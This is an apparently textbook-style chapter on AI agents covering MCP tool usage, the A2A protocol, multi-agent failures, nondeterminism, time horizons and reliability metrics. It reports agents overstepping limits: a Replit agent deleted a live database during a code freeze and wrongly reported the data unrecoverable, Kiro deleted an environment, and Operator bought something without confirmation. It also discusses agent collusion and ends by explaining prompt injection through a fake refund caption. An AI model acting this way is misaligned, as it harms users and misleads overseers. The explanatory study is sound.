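*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined what MCP tools allow agents to do. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected 73,338 possible servers from GitHub and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers. Filtering with the help of Claude Sonnet 4.5 left 19,388 genuine servers with 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026. The model then sorted the tools into three groups. As a check, fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labeled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time.

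| Group | Example | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception: reads data | Search for tickets | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning: analyzes data or ideas | Work through a biomedical question | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action: changes something outside the agent | Send cryptocurrency | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Half of the tools only read data, but developers mostly downloaded servers with tools that take actions. Over the 16 months, the share of action tools in monthly downloads rose from 27% to 65%. Stein attributes most of the rise to general-purpose tools that operate a browser or a whole computer. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads, so the figures describe coding agents much better than agents used on support desks.

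The download figures cover only the 3,854 servers that Stein could match to download records, and they count installations rather than calls. They also leave out servers that people use over the internet without installing anything. The study counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server, which could inflate the share of action tools. For example, a developer might install a browser server only to read web pages, but its clicking and typing tools would count as well. The trend towards action is large enough that it probably reflects a real change in what developers give their agents, but the data cannot show how often agents used these tools to change anything.

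As part of a project with the UK's financial authorities, Stein also counted servers that can make payments. Their number rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This count does not include agents that pay through a general-purpose browser.

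## The Agent2Agent protocol and systems of several agents, 2025 and 2026

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for handing a task from one agent to another. A tool such as track_parcel does one narrow job with the arguments it receives, but some tasks are more open-ended. Suppose the shop wants the courier to find out how the lamp in order B208 cracked, because the shop can claim back the €60 refund if the courier broke it. The shop can't list the steps of that investigation in advance, but it could use A2A to hand the task to the courier's own agent, if the courier has one for such work.

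### Older languages for agents

Researchers worked on the same problem in the 1990s. They designed KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) and later FIPA-ACL, named after a standards consortium, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents. Both languages gave hand-programmed agents a fixed set of message types. They drew on speech act theory, a branch of philosophy about what people do with words, such as asking or promising. In KQML, the shop's question might look like this:

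```
(ask-one
   :sender    refund-desk
   :receiver  courier
   :ontology  parcel-damage
   :content   (CAUSE B208 ?cause))
```

The word `ask-one` is a performative, which specifies the type of message, in this case a question that needs one answer. The ontology is a shared vocabulary that defines terms such as CAUSE. A simple program can process this message, but only if its programmers adopted the same vocabulary beforehand, and it can't answer a question that the vocabulary has no term for.

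Each A2A message labels its sender as either the caller or the agent and contains one or more parts, which can be text, files or structured data. A2A has no performatives or shared ontology, so the models at each end must infer a message's purpose from its text. This lets agents from different companies cooperate on tasks that nobody planned for, but it also makes misunderstandings easier to miss. For example, "Was order B208 damaged?" could refer to the lamp or to its box, whereas an ontology could have given each its own term.

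### Four objects

The maintainers finalized A2A 1.0, the first stable version, on March 12, 2026. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, reduces the standard to four objects:

- An Agent Card describes an agent, including its skills, its network addresses and how callers must identify themselves.
- A Task is a unit of work with an identifier and a current state.
- A Message is a single communication between the caller and the agent.
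- An Artifact is something the task produced, such as a report.

The courier publishes its card at a fixed path on its website, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`, so the shop's software can find it from the domain name alone. A shortened card might look like this:

```
{
  "name": "Courier claims agent",
  "version": "2.3",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {"protocolBinding": "JSONRPC", "protocolVersion": "1.0", "url": "..."},
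    {"protocolBinding": "JSONRPC", "protocolVersion": "0.3", "url": "..."}
  ],
  "skills": [{
    "id": "check-damage",
    "name": "Damage check",
    "description": "Finds out whether a parcel was damaged in transit",
    "tags": ["parcels", "claims"]
  }]
}
```

The courier lists its interfaces in order of preference. The shop's software uses the first one it supports and attaches the header `A2A-Version: 1.0` to every request. If the header is missing, the courier's agent must treat the request as version 0.3, so it returns an error if it supports only 1.0.

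Ordinary software can handle all of this, but choosing an agent is harder. A skill has a name, a description, tags and perhaps some examples, but no formal definition of what the agent can do. As Ghumare notes, developers therefore need either a model or their own routing rules to decide which agent gets a task. If the shop uses a model, a courier can make the model more likely to choose its agent by rewriting the description, as with tool descriptions in MCP.

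An attacker could copy the courier's card and change only the address, so that the shop's questions went to the attacker. To prevent this, the courier can sign its card, though the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* doesn't require it. The courier's software puts the card into a standard form, so that spacing and the order of fields don't matter, and computes a signature with a private key. The shop checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed the address. A valid signature proves only that the holder of a certain key signed the card, and that holder could be a fraudster, so the shop must still find out whose key it is and decide whether to trust the owner.

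### The nine states of a task

The caller follows a task through its state, which is always one of nine.

| Group | State | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Submitted | The agent has acknowledged the task |
| Active | Working | The agent is processing it |
| Interrupted | Input required | The agent needs more information |
| Interrupted | Authorization required | The agent needs a credential or an approval |
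| Terminal | Completed | The agent reports success |
| Terminal | Failed | The task ended with an error |
| Terminal | Canceled | The task stopped before it was complete |
| Terminal | Rejected | The agent declined the task |
| Unspecified | Unspecified | The state is unknown |

A task in a terminal state accepts no more messages, so a follow-up question starts a new task. By default, the caller's first request stays open until the task reaches a terminal or interrupted state. For a long investigation, the shop can ask for an immediate reply and then check the task periodically, keep a connection open for updates, or give an address for notifications.

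With these states, the lamp investigation might go as follows:

| Step | What happens | Task state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The refund agent asks whether order B208 was damaged in transit | Submitted, then working |
| 2 | The courier's agent requests a photograph | Input required |
| 3 | The refund agent gets one from the customer and sends it with the task's identifier | Working |
| 4 | The courier's agent returns a damage report | Completed |

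The last response contains the report as an artifact:

```
{
  "task": {
    "id": "task-7731",
    "contextId": "ctx-52",
    "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED"},
    "artifacts": [{
      "artifactId": "report-1",
      "name": "Damage report",
      "parts": [{"data": {"order": "B208", "damaged_in_transit": true}}]
    }]
  }
}
```

Agents should return results as artifacts rather than messages, because a caller that loses its connection may miss messages. If the connection fails at step 1, repeating the question could open a second investigation, just as repeating a refund request could pay a customer twice. Each message has an identifier that the courier's agent may use to recognize repeats, but A2A doesn't require this.

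If the courier's agent needed approval to look at security footage from a depot, it would change the task's status to "authorization required". The refund agent could refuse, find someone to approve the request, or, if it was working for another agent, pass the request to that agent. Credentials should go directly to the agent that needs them, because otherwise every agent in the chain might be able to read them.

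### "Completed" does not mean "correct"

A2A's designers assumed that the agent at the other end is opaque. The shop sees the courier's card, the state of the task, and any messages and artifacts the courier's agent returns, but not the agent's model, tools or plan. The card has a version number for the agent but no field for the model, so the courier could replace the model without the shop knowing. This design lets companies work together without revealing how their systems operate. MCP connects an agent to tools and data, while A2A lets it delegate a task to another agent, which may use MCP tools of its own.

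The states are deterministic in that fixed rules govern what can happen next. For example, software will always reject a new message to a completed task. But the courier's agent reports when the task is complete, and a language model may have made that decision.

Suppose the courier's agent finds the driver's note about a dented box and takes "order B208" to mean the parcel. It reports damage, which is true of the box, but the refund agent takes the report to mean that the courier broke the lamp and files a claim for €60. Every message follows the protocol and the task ends in the state "completed", even though neither agent has checked whether the lamp was already cracked when the shop packed it.

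*MAESTRO* (2026), which presents a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found similar failures in experiments. Runs that produced wrong results often finished without a clear error signal. The shop could ask for details that its own software can check, such as the order number and the time of the last scan. Checking these would catch a report on order B280, but not a wrong judgment about how the lamp cracked.

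### How widely companies use A2A

Google launched A2A on April 9, 2025, and donated it to the Linux Foundation on June 23, according to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). IBM's rival Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A that August. On August 17, 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also oversees MCP.

The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that the number of supporting organizations grew from more than 50 to more than 150 in a year. A week later, Google counted "over 100 technology companies". The two may have counted different things. Neither figure measures use, since a company can endorse a standard without sending any tasks through it.

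Named products are better evidence. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), Huawei has made A2A the standard link between its phone assistant, Celia, and the agents inside apps, and Tencent is connecting WeChat to such assistants. The cloud services of Google, Microsoft and Amazon also support A2A, but that doesn't show how many of their customers use it. None of these announcements gives the number of tasks that agents exchange, so A2A is hard to compare with MCP, which at least has download counts.

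### Orchestration

A2A carries tasks between agents but leaves developers to decide which agents should do what. Arranging this is called orchestration. Suppose a customer writes about a cracked lamp, a late rug and a wrong invoice. An orchestrator, which can be an agent or a fixed program, might have five jobs:

- splitting the message into three tasks
- routing each task to an agent with the right tools
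- keeping shared state, such as a list of refunds already paid
- reviewing the results before anyone writes to the customer
- recovering from failures, for instance by trying again or calling an employee

A fixed program suits similar cases, as in the choice between workflows and agents. If a model divides the work instead, the division is sampled and can vary between runs.

In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) added support for A2A 1.0 to its toolkit for building agents. An outside agent can join any of four arrangements in the toolkit. In a sequential workflow, each agent works on the previous one's output. In a concurrent workflow, agents work at the same time. A handoff transfers control from one agent to another, and in a group chat the agents share one conversation.

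Sharing state is particularly difficult in a system of several agents. A single agent has its whole history in one context until the harness has to shorten it, but each member of a team has its own context and learns about the others' work only from messages or shared records. If the lamp agent reports "refund issued" without the amount, the invoice agent can't work out the new total.

### Whether several agents beat one

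*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google and MIT, makes the most thorough comparison so far. It tests a single agent and four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of 260 configurations. All had the same tools and the same maximum total number of steps, so each member of a team got fewer steps than an agent working alone.

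| Arrangement | Who communicates with whom | Overhead compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Nobody; a final component joins the results without comparing them | 58% |
| Decentralized | Every agent with every other | 263% |
| Centralized | An orchestrator with each agent | 285% |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator with each agent, plus some direct exchanges | 515% |

The results ranged from a large gain to a large loss. The percentages in the last two columns are relative changes, so the rise in finance from 34.9% to 63.1% counts as +80.8%.

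| Task | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralized) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralized) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralized) | −11% (independent) |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Every kind of team also did 2% to 15% worse than a single agent at fixing software. On command-line tasks, independent agents did 2% better than a single agent, while centralized teams did 19% worse.

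Records of the runs help explain why the results differed between finance and Minecraft. Financial questions split into parts that agents can research in parallel, such as company filings and news. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent only had to look up the recipe, place the stone and craft the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to craft the wall. Messages between the agents used much of the budget.

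Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent scored above about 45%, though decentralized teams still gained a little on office tasks, where the single agent scored 62.9%. The statistical model behind the 45% figure explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, although it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. Two of the benchmarks used just 20 tasks per configuration, so small differences there could be due to chance. The language models tested date from 2025 or earlier. If the 45% pattern holds for newer ones, teams will help less on these tasks but could still help on harder ones.

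Adding more copies of a weak model is unlikely to help. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), teams of models with seven or eight billion parameters got steadily worse as more models were added. With models about ten times as large, accuracy on reasoning tasks peaked and then fell sharply as teams grew. Team size had less effect on accuracy for questions that depended more on knowledge.

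A single agent can sometimes replace a team of specialized agents. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) turned the members of a team into written skills that one agent could select. The single agent performed nearly as well as the team, with far fewer tokens and less delay. It chose skills less accurately once the collection passed a certain size, mainly because some skills were easy to confuse, but sorting them into groups helped. A customer support agent, for example, would probably have more difficulty choosing between skills for "damaged item" and "faulty item" than choosing among ten unrelated ones.

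For its own work, the shop would do well to start with one agent and add others only if the tasks can be divided into independent parts. To investigate the lamp, though, the shop needs information from the courier's agent, because its own agent has no access to the courier's records. This is true even if two agents are slower and less reliable than one would be with the same access.

### How errors spread

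Kim and colleagues have often-striking figures for error amplification, 17.2 times for independent agents and 4.4 times for centralized teams. These are estimates, based on the text of the runs, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. They don't mean that a team gives 17 times as many wrong answers. For that, the researchers used a simpler ratio, where E is the share of tasks that fail:

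A = E_team / E_single

The ratio of a team's failure rate to a single agent's was only about 1.1 to 1.3 overall. In Minecraft, a single agent failed 43.2% of the time and an independent team 83.0%, a ratio of 1.92. A ratio of 17 would be impossible there, because a team that failed every time would reach only 2.3. In finance, the centralized team's ratio was 0.57, so it failed less often than the single agent.

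The independent agents didn't communicate, so they couldn't have misled each other. Their mistakes reached the final answer because nothing compared the results. The gap between 17.2 and 4.4 is therefore better evidence that checking work reduces errors than that errors spread from agent to agent.

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, covers a wider range of failures. It sorts them into 14 types in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents and inadequate checking of the result. Its labels were consistent, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that the MAST collection now has 1,642 records of runs from seven toolkits, labeled by a language model. MAST is useful for finding where a team of agents went wrong, but it can't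 show that a single agent would have done better, because a single agent can also misread its instructions or skip a check.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three individual failures among agents that estimated probabilities for market questions. In one, criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In the third, a team seeking consensus moved towards the midpoint of its estimates. Single cases can't show how common these failures are, but they show that adding a reviewer is not enough. If the shop's reviewing agent reads only the courier's report, it cannot discover that the report was about the box.

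The source of a failure is also hard to find afterwards. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief by Nugteren for the Canadian institute Mila, cites a 2025 study in which AI systems identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the exact step only 14.2% of the time. Human experts, who had the full logs, needed more than 30 hours to label them and marked 15–30% of cases as uncertain. With A2A, the shop and the courier would each have only their own logs unless they agreed to share them.

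### Risks that arise from interaction

Testing each agent separately can miss failures that appear only when agents work together. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes new failures created by interaction from familiar ones that interaction makes more or less common. Nugteren describes miscoordination, conflict and collusion as three kinds of risk. Cascades, in which one failure sets off others, can follow from miscoordination or happen without any agent malfunctioning.

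Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. For example, two agents might both refund the lamp because neither knows about the other's payment. The evidence is strongest for this kind of failure, and includes the Minecraft experiments and many of the runs in MAST.

Conflict arises when agents have competing goals. The courier has to pay if its agent confirms that the courier broke the lamp, so it might instruct the agent to reject doubtful claims. A2A's task states would not reveal such an instruction. The courier would have this conflict of interest even without AI, which makes the risk plausible, but that doesn't tell us how often agents will act on it or how much harm they will do.

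The standard example of a cascade is the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when a single large sell order set off reactions among trading algorithms that temporarily erased nearly $1 trillion in market value within minutes. Nugteren notes that no individual system malfunctioned. The event is strong evidence that automated systems can destabilize one another, but it did not involve language models. Agents that interpret text could respond more flexibly than trading algorithms, or they could repeat the same mistake because many of them use the same model. If hundreds of shops rely on one courier's agent, a fault in it could also cause hundreds of wrong refunds at once. One legal proposal would regulate such widely reused "base agents".

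Nugteren also cites a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% for either model alone. Nugteren attributes the failure "solely" to interaction, but as the study's title, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, indicates, someone was deliberately combining the models to get a harmful result. The experiment is good evidence that two models can be less safe together than separately, but much weaker evidence that ordinary agents will produce such results by accident.

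Collusion, in which agents coordinate in ways that harm others, has the weakest support of the three risks in Nugteren's brief. For example, the pricing agents of two couriers might keep their rates high. Nugteren argues that interaction risks are "not theoretical", but neither of the brief's two examples, the software experiment and the Flash Crash, involves agents colluding. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists collusion among the tendencies that developers should evaluate, which is a sign of concern but not evidence of how often it occurs. Testing one model at a time is also a poor way to detect collusion, because two pricing agents might settle on high rates only after reacting to each other's prices.

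## Variation and error over many steps: what the measurements show

An agent may open the right policy for the cracked lamp on one run and the wrong one on the next. Researchers have to repeat the same task many times to measure how often this happens.

### Sources of variation

An agent's runs can differ because of sampling, small changes in the model's arithmetic, or changes in the outside world. Setting the temperature to zero removes the variation from sampling.

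The scores themselves can still change slightly because a computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the total. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it there. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Language models use more digits, but they add enormous numbers of products, and the order still matters.

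In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified changing batch sizes as the main cause of this variation, a finding summarized in *Defeating Nondeterminism In LLM Inference*. Servers process requests from many users together in batches, and the size of the batch changes how the software splits up the sums. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. A common earlier explanation was that the many processors on a chip finish in an unpredictable order, which *Notes & Learnings* (2025) calls the "concurrency + floating point" hypothesis.

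He's team sent a large open model the same request, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. When the team rewrote the routines to add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page by Morph, which sells code-editing software, puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34%.

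Such small changes matter at temperature zero only if the top two tokens are almost tied. If "refund" scores 2.0001 and "ask" scores 2.0000, greedy decoding picks "refund" without a random draw. If a rounding error raises the score for "ask" by 0.0002, greedy decoding picks "ask" instead, which can change the agent's action. With sampling at temperature 1, the same rise would change the probabilities by less than 0.01 percentage points.

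### Why temperature zero does not make an agent repeatable

Even with identical arithmetic, an agent's runs can diverge because its context includes the results of its tool calls. The courier's server might return the delivery record on Monday and time out on Tuesday. A new timestamp or a different order of search results also changes the model's input, and therefore the scores the model computes.

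Developers may not be able to set the temperature. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents at temperature zero, but they had to leave the reasoning models at their default settings because the providers don't let users change the temperature.

A developer who needs to reproduce a past run can record every tool result and feed the same results back to the model in the same order. This helps an investigator, but it doesn't predict how the agent will behave when the tool results are new. Repeatability also doesn't guarantee quality. If a perfectly repeatable agent opens the wrong policy for the cracked lamp, it will do so every time it receives that message in the same circumstances.

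### How errors add up

Many tasks require a long series of correct steps. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, all of them succeed with probability p^n.

| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

Raising an agent's per-step success rate, p, from 99% to 99.9% is barely noticeable in a single step, but over 100 steps it increases the overall success rate from 37% to 90%. The number of steps at which an agent succeeds half the time is ln 0.5 / ln p, or roughly 0.69/(1 − p). This is 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999, so an agent with a tenth of the error rate can complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

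The formula treats every error as fatal, which is too pessimistic. An agent that opens the wrong policy may notice and open the right one. Other errors, such as looking up the same delivery record twice, cost a little money and don't affect the result. If an agent makes an error with probability e, repairs a share r of its errors, and a share h of the remainder is harmless, the chance of finishing the task becomes

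(1 − e(1 − r)(1 − h))^n

If an agent makes errors in 1% of its steps, 80% of those errors are repaired, and half of the rest are harmless, then one step in a thousand does lasting damage. The agent would complete 90% of its 100-step tasks, compared with 37% at the same error rate if every error made the task fail.

But real errors are not independent. In the lamp example, every later step followed from the wrong policy page. The agent also has to catch some errors before it acts, because the shop can't simply take back a refund.

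### How long a task an agent can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how an agent's success rate changes with the length of a task. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and defines each task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times, though it has to estimate the length of some tasks. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results to find the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures difficulty. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions, so a horizon in hours can't be converted directly into a number of steps.

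GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. METR updated its measurements on November 20, 2026, with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

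If errors occurred at a constant rate per hour of human work, as the simple formula assumes, an agent would need about one-seventeenth of GPT-5's error rate to raise the task length at which it succeeds half the time from 2 hours and 17 minutes to a 40-hour week. METR's data on GPT-5 don't fit the formula well, though. The formula predicts that GPT-5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 44 minutes, about 32% of the length at which it succeeds half the time, but the measured figure was 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). GPT-5 therefore failed more often on fairly short tasks than a constant error rate would predict.

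The repeated runs suggest a reason. In six attempts at each task that takes an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had been a coin toss, all six attempts would have ended the same way on only about 3% of tasks, instead of about two-thirds. Some tasks probably contain a step that GPT-5 could almost never do, and a near-zero chance of success at one step makes the chance of completing the whole task near zero. (Six runs can't separate "always" from "usually", since an agent with a 90% success rate has a 53% chance of six successes in a row.) Consistent failures are easier to manage than random ones, because a developer can identify the tasks and give them to a person.

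Task length is also an uneven guide to difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

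The trend in time horizons is better established than any single model's horizon. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks at the time were long enough to challenge it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

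### Benchmarks and ordinary work

METR's original tasks are self-contained, and software can check the results. Agents do worse when a task depends on judgment. For the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff judged none of the resulting evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

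In OpenAI's internal data, agents' success rates varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. An average across both kinds of task would mislead a manager who needs agents for only one of them.

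In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. Naam estimates that the 80% horizon implied by benchmarks was 26.7 hours on September 1, 2026, 133 times the central estimate for work inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes). The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from a general index of AI capabilities, not from METR's runs. An 80% threshold is also very sensitive to requests that nobody could fulfill. If a fifth of the requests at a company were impossible, even a perfect agent could only just reach 80%.

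### Measuring reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton studied reliability separately from ability. They released their paper in February 2026 and presented a revised version that summer at the machine-learning conference ICML. It covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from early 2024 to mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

The researchers used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used only the other 26. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, or made tools fail with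 a probability of 20%.

Twelve metrics summarize the results. The one for outcome consistency measures whether an agent succeeds or fails at the same task every time. If p is the share of successful runs on a task, the variance of the result is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives the score for the task:

1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)²

The agent's overall score is the average over all tasks.

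| Share of successful runs (p) | Consistency score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 |

An agent that always fails scores 1 because its failures are completely consistent, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy. Two agents might each succeed in 60% of their runs. If one always solves the same six tasks out of ten, it scores 1, and the shop can learn which four not to give it. If the other has a 60% chance of success on every task, it scores 0.04, and the shop can't predict which requests it will fail.

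Using five runs per task inflates the score somewhat. An agent that succeeds at random half the time can't split five runs evenly between success and failure, and its expected score is 0.2 instead of 0.

The results for all twelve metrics fall into four groups:

| Group | What the researchers compared | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 metrics) | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions and costs across identical runs | Outcomes were inconsistent for all models; agents chose similar actions but in varying order |
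| Robustness (3) | Accuracy with failing tools, new data formats or reworded requests | Most agents coped well with failures and new formats, but rewording still hurt many of them |
| Predictability (3) | The agent's stated confidence and its actual success | Confidence matched average success better in newer models, but on GAIA it was no better at separating successes from failures |
| Safety (2) | How often agents broke rules, and how serious the harm was | The newest models broke far fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

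Overall reliability, an average that leaves out safety, rose much less than accuracy over the 24 months. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a problem. In Mehta's experiment, by contrast, newer models diverged much less often at the second step, but those agents had only three tools and a fixed set of documents.

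The experimental settings may account for part of the lag. The older models ran at temperature zero, while the reasoning models ran at their providers' defaults, which may include sampling. This difference could make any gain in consistency among the newer models look smaller than it was. The researchers also used only one harness per benchmark, and another might have produced a different profile. They relied on a language model to judge safety violations.

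Rabanser and colleagues accept that improving models would solve the reliability problem if agents became perfectly accurate, because an agent that is always right is also always consistent. But they point out that agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. This seems to be true of the most recent models too. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met its standard for employees. The test measured quality, so it doesn't show how much the models vary between runs.

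### When variation helps

Variation is useful when an agent can make several attempts and a reliable test can pick out a good one. Imagine a coding agent that has a 30% chance of fixing any given bug. If it makes ten independent attempts and an automated test recognizes a correct fix, the chance that at least one attempt works is

1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97

A perfectly consistent agent with the same average accuracy would fix the same 30% of bugs every time, so ten attempts would still fix only 30%. Its consistency score would be 1, compared with 0.16 for the first agent, but the first agent would be far more useful here.

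The benefit depends on how reliably the test rejects wrong fixes. If the test also accepts 5% of wrong fixes, about 90% of the accepted fixes are correct; if it accepts 20% of wrong fixes, only 68% are. More attempts don't improve these percentages, because they produce more wrong fixes as well as more right ones.

A customer support agent can sample several proposed actions and carry out the most common one, since it can't try several refunds and keep the best one. Voting this way corrects occasional mistakes but reinforces a mistake that the model makes in most runs. With five independent votes between two options, an agent that is right 80% of the time reaches the right decision 94% of the time. If it is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because the policy is confusing, voting lowers that to 32%.

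### Failures without an attacker

In one incident that Rabanser and colleagues cite, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that controls a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A test of a model might check whether it can recognize that a purchase needs approval, but a test of an agent has to check whether the purchase stops until the user approves it. If the model decides when to ask, that safeguard is stochastic too, so one successful run is weak evidence that it will work next time.

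In July 2025, a Replit agent building an application for the software investor Jason Lemkin deleted a live database during a code freeze. The database included records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it by rolling the database back to an earlier version. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones and offer a mode for planning without changing code.

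Testing the model alone could have shown how often it writes a deletion command after an instruction to stop, but not that the harness would run the command on live data. A rare failure would also be easy to miss. If an agent deletes something important in 1% of runs, five test runs have a 95% chance of missing it. It takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, and they need to take place on a copy of the system.

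In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption to an Amazon cloud service the previous December. According to the newspaper's sources, engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, not AI. It said that an employee's role had broader permissions than intended and that any developer tool could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one region in China.

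The two accounts are compatible, because the role made the deletion possible and, if the newspaper's sources are right, the model chose it from the available actions. Amazon also said that, by default, Kiro asks for authorization before it acts. A test with the default settings could therefore have passed without revealing what would happen under the permissions the engineers used.

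## Hostile text, permissions and unintended actions

The Replit agent and Kiro did their damage without an attacker. An attacker can also try to make an agent misbehave by putting text where the agent will read it, hoping the model will take it as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

Suppose the customer with the cracked lamp sends a photograph with a caption stating that the shop has approved a €100 refund for order B208. The shop has not approved a refund, and the lamp cost €60. The model might ignore the caption on most runs but request the €100 refund on some.

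### Instructions and data in one stream

The attack is possible because of how the harness builds the context, which is by joining texts end to end:

x = instructions + tool descriptions + customer's message + tool results

The function f(x; θ) receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens. The shop's instructions, unlike the caption, should have authority over the agent, but any part of the sequence can raise or lower the score of the next action. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give the shop's instructions more weight than text from a tool. This training makes the model less likely to obey the caption but can't guarantee that it won't, because the markers are also tokens and affect the output only through the same learned parameters as the rest of the text.

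The request fits the schema, and nothing in it shows which sentence in the context led the model to write it. The deterministic payment software therefore pays unless it also compares the amount with the price.

Databases once had a similar problem. Many early web programs built a command in SQL, the standard database language, by pasting a visitor's text into it:

```
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = 'O'Brien'
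```

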